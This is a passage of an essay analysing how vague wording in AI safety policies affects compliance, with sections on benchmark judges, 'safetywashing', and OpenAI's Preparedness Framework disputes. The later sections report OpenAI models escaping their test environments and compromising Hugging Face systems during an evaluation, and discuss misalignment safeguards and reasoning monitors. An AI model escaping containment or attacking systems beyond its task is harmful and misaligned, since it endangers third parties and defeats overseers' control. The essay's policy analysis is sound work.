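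Neither way of judging is necessarily the right one. Courts read a statute as a whole, and a sensible judge of model replies might excuse a slightly long one because it was thorough. But a court must explain why it lets one provision limit another, whereas a model may do it without anyone noticing. A company that publishes a compliance rate for its specification should therefore state whether the judge saw one rule at a time or the whole text.

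Liao and colleagues had mixed success in making the judges consistent. Forcing them to go through the rules one by one helped three models and made two worse. Training one judge for consistency reduced its rate of conflicting verdicts from 71% to 38%. Automated rewriting of the rules resolved the conflict in about a fifth of scenarios and created a new one in 4%. The two best rewrites stated explicitly which rules take priority.

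Other researchers try to settle the boundary cases in the text. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment of more than 300 lines. A model reads all of it for every conversation, which few employees would do. The same document is the source for labelling guidelines, customer documentation and tests. This shortens the translation chain, because someone who corrects the definition can regenerate the rest from it.

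### When a safety score measures capability

A benchmark score can make a promise look exact even if the benchmark measures something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

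Many safety benchmarks correlated closely with the capability score, including two common measures of alignment. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which a model grades replies to 80 multi-part questions, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. They note that different capability tests correlate with one another at only 67.5% on average, but that comparison favours their argument, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test. The combined score accounts for 71% of the variation in the capability tests, so a typical capability test should correlate with it at about 84% (√0.71). By that standard, MT-Bench behaves much like a capability test, and Chatbot Arena rather less so.

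Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A policy might require each new model to score higher than the last on an alignment benchmark. That requirement includes a system, a measure, a comparison and a level, but the company might satisfy it just by training a larger model. The same doubt applies to Guo and Wolfe's results for OpenAI. The newer models complied with the Model Spec more often, but they were also more capable, so the increase alone doesn't show how much of it came from safety training. Testing one model before and after its safety training would help.

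A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that understands instructions better will probably cause fewer accidents, and a buyer may not care why. The 26 models also ranged from tiny to fairly large, which tends to strengthen correlations. Among today's leading models, which are closer in ability, the same benchmark might reveal more about differences in safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. They found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, and recommend that designers of new benchmarks publish the correlation.

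### People reading vague policies

Vague wording can also affect whether people trust a company. The best-known kind of company policy to test is the privacy policy. Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, collected vague terms from 15 of them and asked people to compare the terms in pairs. They ranked the terms with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each term i a strength s such that

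P(readers find i vaguer than j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If one term's vagueness score were three times another's, people would call it the vaguer term in 75% of comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues then varied the wording of short scenarios in surveys. As the wording became vaguer, people accepted less privacy risk and were less willing to share their information.

If readers of AI policies react similarly, a company loses some trust when it writes vaguely to limit its obligations. But survey participants have to read the sentence, while most customers never open the policy. A regulator reading a safety framework is also making a different decision from a customer deciding whether to share an address.

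Dong and colleagues tested whether readers could apply a policy consistently. They wrote 20 university policies on speech about harm or violence, ranging from a commitment to a "welcoming environment" to wording based on the legal test for incitement. American adults, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, decided whether the policies permitted or prohibited the conduct in 20 real campus disputes. Each policy had 30 readers. A policy's ambiguity in a given case is 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of readers who judged that it permits the conduct. An even split gives 1, and a 27–3 split gives 0.36.

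The concreteness of a policy's wording had little relation to how much its readers disagreed. A model's direct ratings of ambiguity worked only slightly better. When a model instead simulated readers deciding actual cases, the results had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results, which is useful but too weak to replace people. In a further test, Dong and colleagues constructed policies that sounded decisive but divided simulated readers, and the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. A company that wants to know whether "strong protection" is clear would learn more by asking ten employees to apply it to the same five incidents than by searching the policy for vague words.

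They also tested the idea, close to Eisenberg's, that vague statements attract wider support. In public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment with small-group political discussions, people were less likely to agree strongly with an ambiguous statement, and opponents' positions hardly changed. These results are some evidence against the idea that vagueness builds consensus, but the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers, and other differences between the statements could explain the results. Eisenberg was also writing about organisations, whose members have to keep working together after they agree on a goal.

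The participants in all these experiments had only the text. Courts also have precedents and appeals, and an engineer at Microsoft can ask a colleague what a requirement means. People inside a well-run company may therefore disagree less than the participants did, though the experiments are a better guide to what happens when outsiders read the policy alone. Researchers could measure the difference by giving two groups of employees the same rule and cases, and letting only one group question the person who wrote the rule.

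## Disputed cases in which the wording of a policy mattered

Participants in an experiment lose nothing by misreading a rule, but a company whose policy is disputed may have to delay a product or risk a penalty. It also comes under pressure to explain publicly what it thinks the policy means. OpenAI faced two such disputes in 2026, both over the cybersecurity part of its Preparedness Framework.

These two disputes are not a fair sample of company policies, since both concern one part of one table published by OpenAI. Outsiders could object only because OpenAI had published thresholds exact enough to compare with events and had then reported the events. NVIDIA's promise of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" is so vague that it could hardly lead to such a dispute. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that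 only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. The cases show how wording can matter, but they don't show how often it does or that OpenAI's text is worse than its rivals'.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, reports that the model reached the company's preset level on all three tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and simulated attacks on networks. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

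Most of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for a High model protect against misuse by customers or theft of the weights. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These are supposed to contain a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

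Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had already set out its defence in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any High cyber model. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

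The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework, but in a different column of the table from the duty. It is in the column that describes the risk, which is that a model with long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and undermine the company's control of every other risk. The duty is in the next column, which lists the safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." If the safeguards column is the rule and the risk column only explains it, Calvin is right. OpenAI can answer that a safeguard exists to reduce the risk beside it, and that the only risk in that row that involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy.

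A second table in the framework gives the critics some support. It lists long-range autonomy as a subject of research and says that, as a potential response, OpenAI would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model were High or Critical in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the separate duty for cyber models therefore adds little, since High capability plus autonomy would already call for a report, and lawyers tend to avoid interpretations that make a clause redundant. But this argument isn't conclusive, because the table lists only potential responses and a report on safeguards is not the same as the safeguards themselves.

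An outside reader had marked the clause as uncertain in April 2025, the month OpenAI published it. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse a release. It also means that OpenAI had about ten months to correct the text. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI was responsible for fixing any confusion in the text before the launch.

### A condition without a test

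If OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the duty depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough to realise a High threat such as a cyber attack. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

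Evidence in the system card supports both sides. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. But a US government testing centre found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI's defence relied primarily on what the model could not do, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, noted that the gains it had measured "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability".

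OpenAI also applied different standards to the two abilities. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen that demonstrated. If it had also needed to rule out long-range autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards, because a company can hardly rule out an ability without a robust test. The clause doesn't specify which standard applies.

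OpenAI had some protection in place because it had monitored its staff's use of internal models for five months, though only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way that a report on internal safeguards would have to show. But it thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

The clause lacked a clear level, one of the seven parts of a technical claim, because readers could not tell whether High cyber capability was enough to trigger the duty. Autonomy had no measure, no level and no rule for uncertain results. The duty concerns use inside the company, so the relevant date was when that use became "large-scale". The clause gives no number for that, and outsiders could see only the public release. Neither side discussed this gap in Nolan's report.

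Better drafting would have changed the argument about the release more than the release itself. If the safeguards column had mentioned autonomy, the Midas Project could no longer have based its case on the wording, but it could still have disputed the proxy tests. If the column had said "regardless of autonomy", OpenAI would have had to build stronger safeguards, restrict internal use or amend the framework. Amending it would have been easiest, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes a justification. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained that the law requires a company to do little more than adopt a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Clear wording would at least have forced OpenAI to announce that it was removing a safeguard, instead of explaining that it had never meant to promise one.

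The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not seem to have announced any action over this clause since. OpenAI promised to make the clause's meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it has not yet published one.

### Whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation, its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

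In that statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It called the incident "unprecedented" but did not say whether either model was High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework. In an update a week later, OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model, an internal research prototype, and would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation.

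In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, Nolan (2026) quoted Calvin as saying, before the review, that the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria for Critical. On the same question, Johnston thought that "a plain reading of it would say yes". Whether the model had reached Critical mattered because OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the level.

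The framework gives two ways to reach Critical, and the plain reading is harder to defend for the first, which requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems. Johnston conceded that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough. The models also may not have shown this ability against "many" such systems.

The second way requires a model to devise and carry out "novel strategies" against "hardened targets", given only "a high level desired goal". This seems closer to what happened. OpenAI wrote in its statement that advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". But the framework defines neither "novel" nor "hardened". The last condition is also hard to apply, because the models had a specific test to solve, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

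In February, OpenAI used the risk column to narrow the duty beside it. The same reasoning would have helped its critics in July. In the row for Critical, the risk column gives operations involving "novel zero-days", meaning previously unknown flaws, as an example of a novel operation, and lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets. OpenAI had reported that the models used such flaws. To be consistent, OpenAI should also use the risk column to interpret the Critical threshold, even though this widens it.

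Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not qualify as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works".

### What OpenAI said and what it paused

OpenAI gave a partial answer on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a post about Astra, a model that had no part in the incident. The post states that the company had assessed previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High rather than Critical, but it does not mention the research prototype. On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified the prototype as the main cause of the incident but still gave it no level.

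| Date | What OpenAI said about levels | What it had paused or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 and 28 | Nothing about the models involved; a review to follow | The research prototype, which it deactivated |
| August 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol is High; it cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Astra may be Critical | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run; many other Astra workloads |
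| September 1 | Astra is Critical, the first model at that level | Only some smaller experimental runs; the large run had restarted on August 28 |

OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, implying that the prototype had never received that rating. A rating would have made little difference to the prototype, which was already out of use, but it would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets "novel" and "hardened". They will need to know that when the next model's rating is in doubt.

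For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI must halt work on that model alone, on its successors or on everything of similar ability. "Specified" is weaker than "installed", although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during a Critical model's development. The framework also leaves unclear what OpenAI must do when it cannot rule out that a model is Critical.

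Under a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have treated Astra as Critical from August 7, just as it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and stopped all development until it had set the standards the framework asks for. It stopped only the work that failed its new security rules. Under a more lenient reading, those rules were the required standards, so work that met them could continue. The lenient reading is defensible, and OpenAI held back its largest run for several weeks at what it called significant cost. But it lifted that hold four days before it announced the designation, and a duty to halt has little force if the company also decides when the duty begins.

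The two-week pause is not clear evidence that the threshold worked, either, because OpenAI might have paused without any framework. It said it paused that training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its research environments. On August 18, OpenAI called for a broader approach than the current framework offers.

News reports changed the wording further. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", so Axios made the duty sound milder than it is. In September, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "paused new model training for two weeks". OpenAI had written "certain frontier training", so Fortune made the pause sound broader than it was. A reader of both reports would conclude that OpenAI had done more than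 it promised.

### A summary that is easier to meet

OpenAI's announcement of September 1 begins with a plain-language summary of the first way to reach Critical. The table compares it with the framework.

| Framework | Summary |
|---|---|
| Exploits "of all severity levels" | No mention of severity |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many well-protected systems" |
| "without human intervention" | "without a person guiding each step" |
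| A second way to qualify, through novel attack strategies | Not mentioned |

Most of the changes make the condition easier to meet. A model that needed a person's help once a day would meet the summary's condition but not the framework's. If the summary were the rule, Johnston's doubt about how severe the flaws were would also disappear, so the critics would have had a stronger case in July under OpenAI's September wording.

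The loss does little harm here, because OpenAI reproduces both conditions almost word for word further down the same page, where readers can check the summary against them. But readers can't tell which condition Astra met. OpenAI describes expert-led tests in which the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and concludes that "all together" the evidence puts Astra over the threshold. It isn't obvious that two targets count as "many", as the first condition requires. If Astra instead met the second condition, which doesn't require many targets, the summary describes the wrong condition.

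This threshold has no definite level, since "many" and "hardened" have no numbers or definitions, and it has no rule for uncertainty. OpenAI also never specified which system the resulting duty to halt covers. Clearer text would have let outsiders check the prototype's status in July and might have stopped more of the work on Astra in August. It could not have protected Hugging Face, because nobody proposed a Critical rating for the models until after the incident.

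The February clause might have done so. In July Johnston connected the two disputes, telling Nolan that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied such monitoring to these evaluations. Even on the Midas Project's reading, the framework required misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and running a test is not obviously deployment. Neither side had argued in February about which activities the safeguards must cover, though that condition mattered most in practice.

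OpenAI has since dealt with that gap outside the framework, in the safeguards it published in November. The Japanese-language 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An inspector could test a 35-second limit much more easily than a claim that something is "hardened".

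### What California has acted on

The legal position changed between the two disputes. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. In between, OpenAI had made its separate governance framework the one that counts under SB 53, so by the time critics argued about the word "Critical", it was less clear that breaching the Preparedness Framework would also break the law.

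The wording of SB 53 limited what OpenAI had to report. According to KQED, developers must tell the state about an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, but he later called the omission a mistake.

California has so far relied on older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

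The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another law. The introduction accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". It alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

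The court has not ruled on these allegations. To prove them, Bonta will need to show what OpenAI told the public about its testing and what its staff were actually watching. He won't need to establish whether any model was High or Critical, or what "in conjunction with" applies to. "Constant oversight" has no measure or level, but it is easier to disprove than a commitment to "robust" AI because a single unmonitored evaluation would contradict it. Companies that replace technical conditions with reassuring everyday words may therefore take on more legal risk than they avoid.
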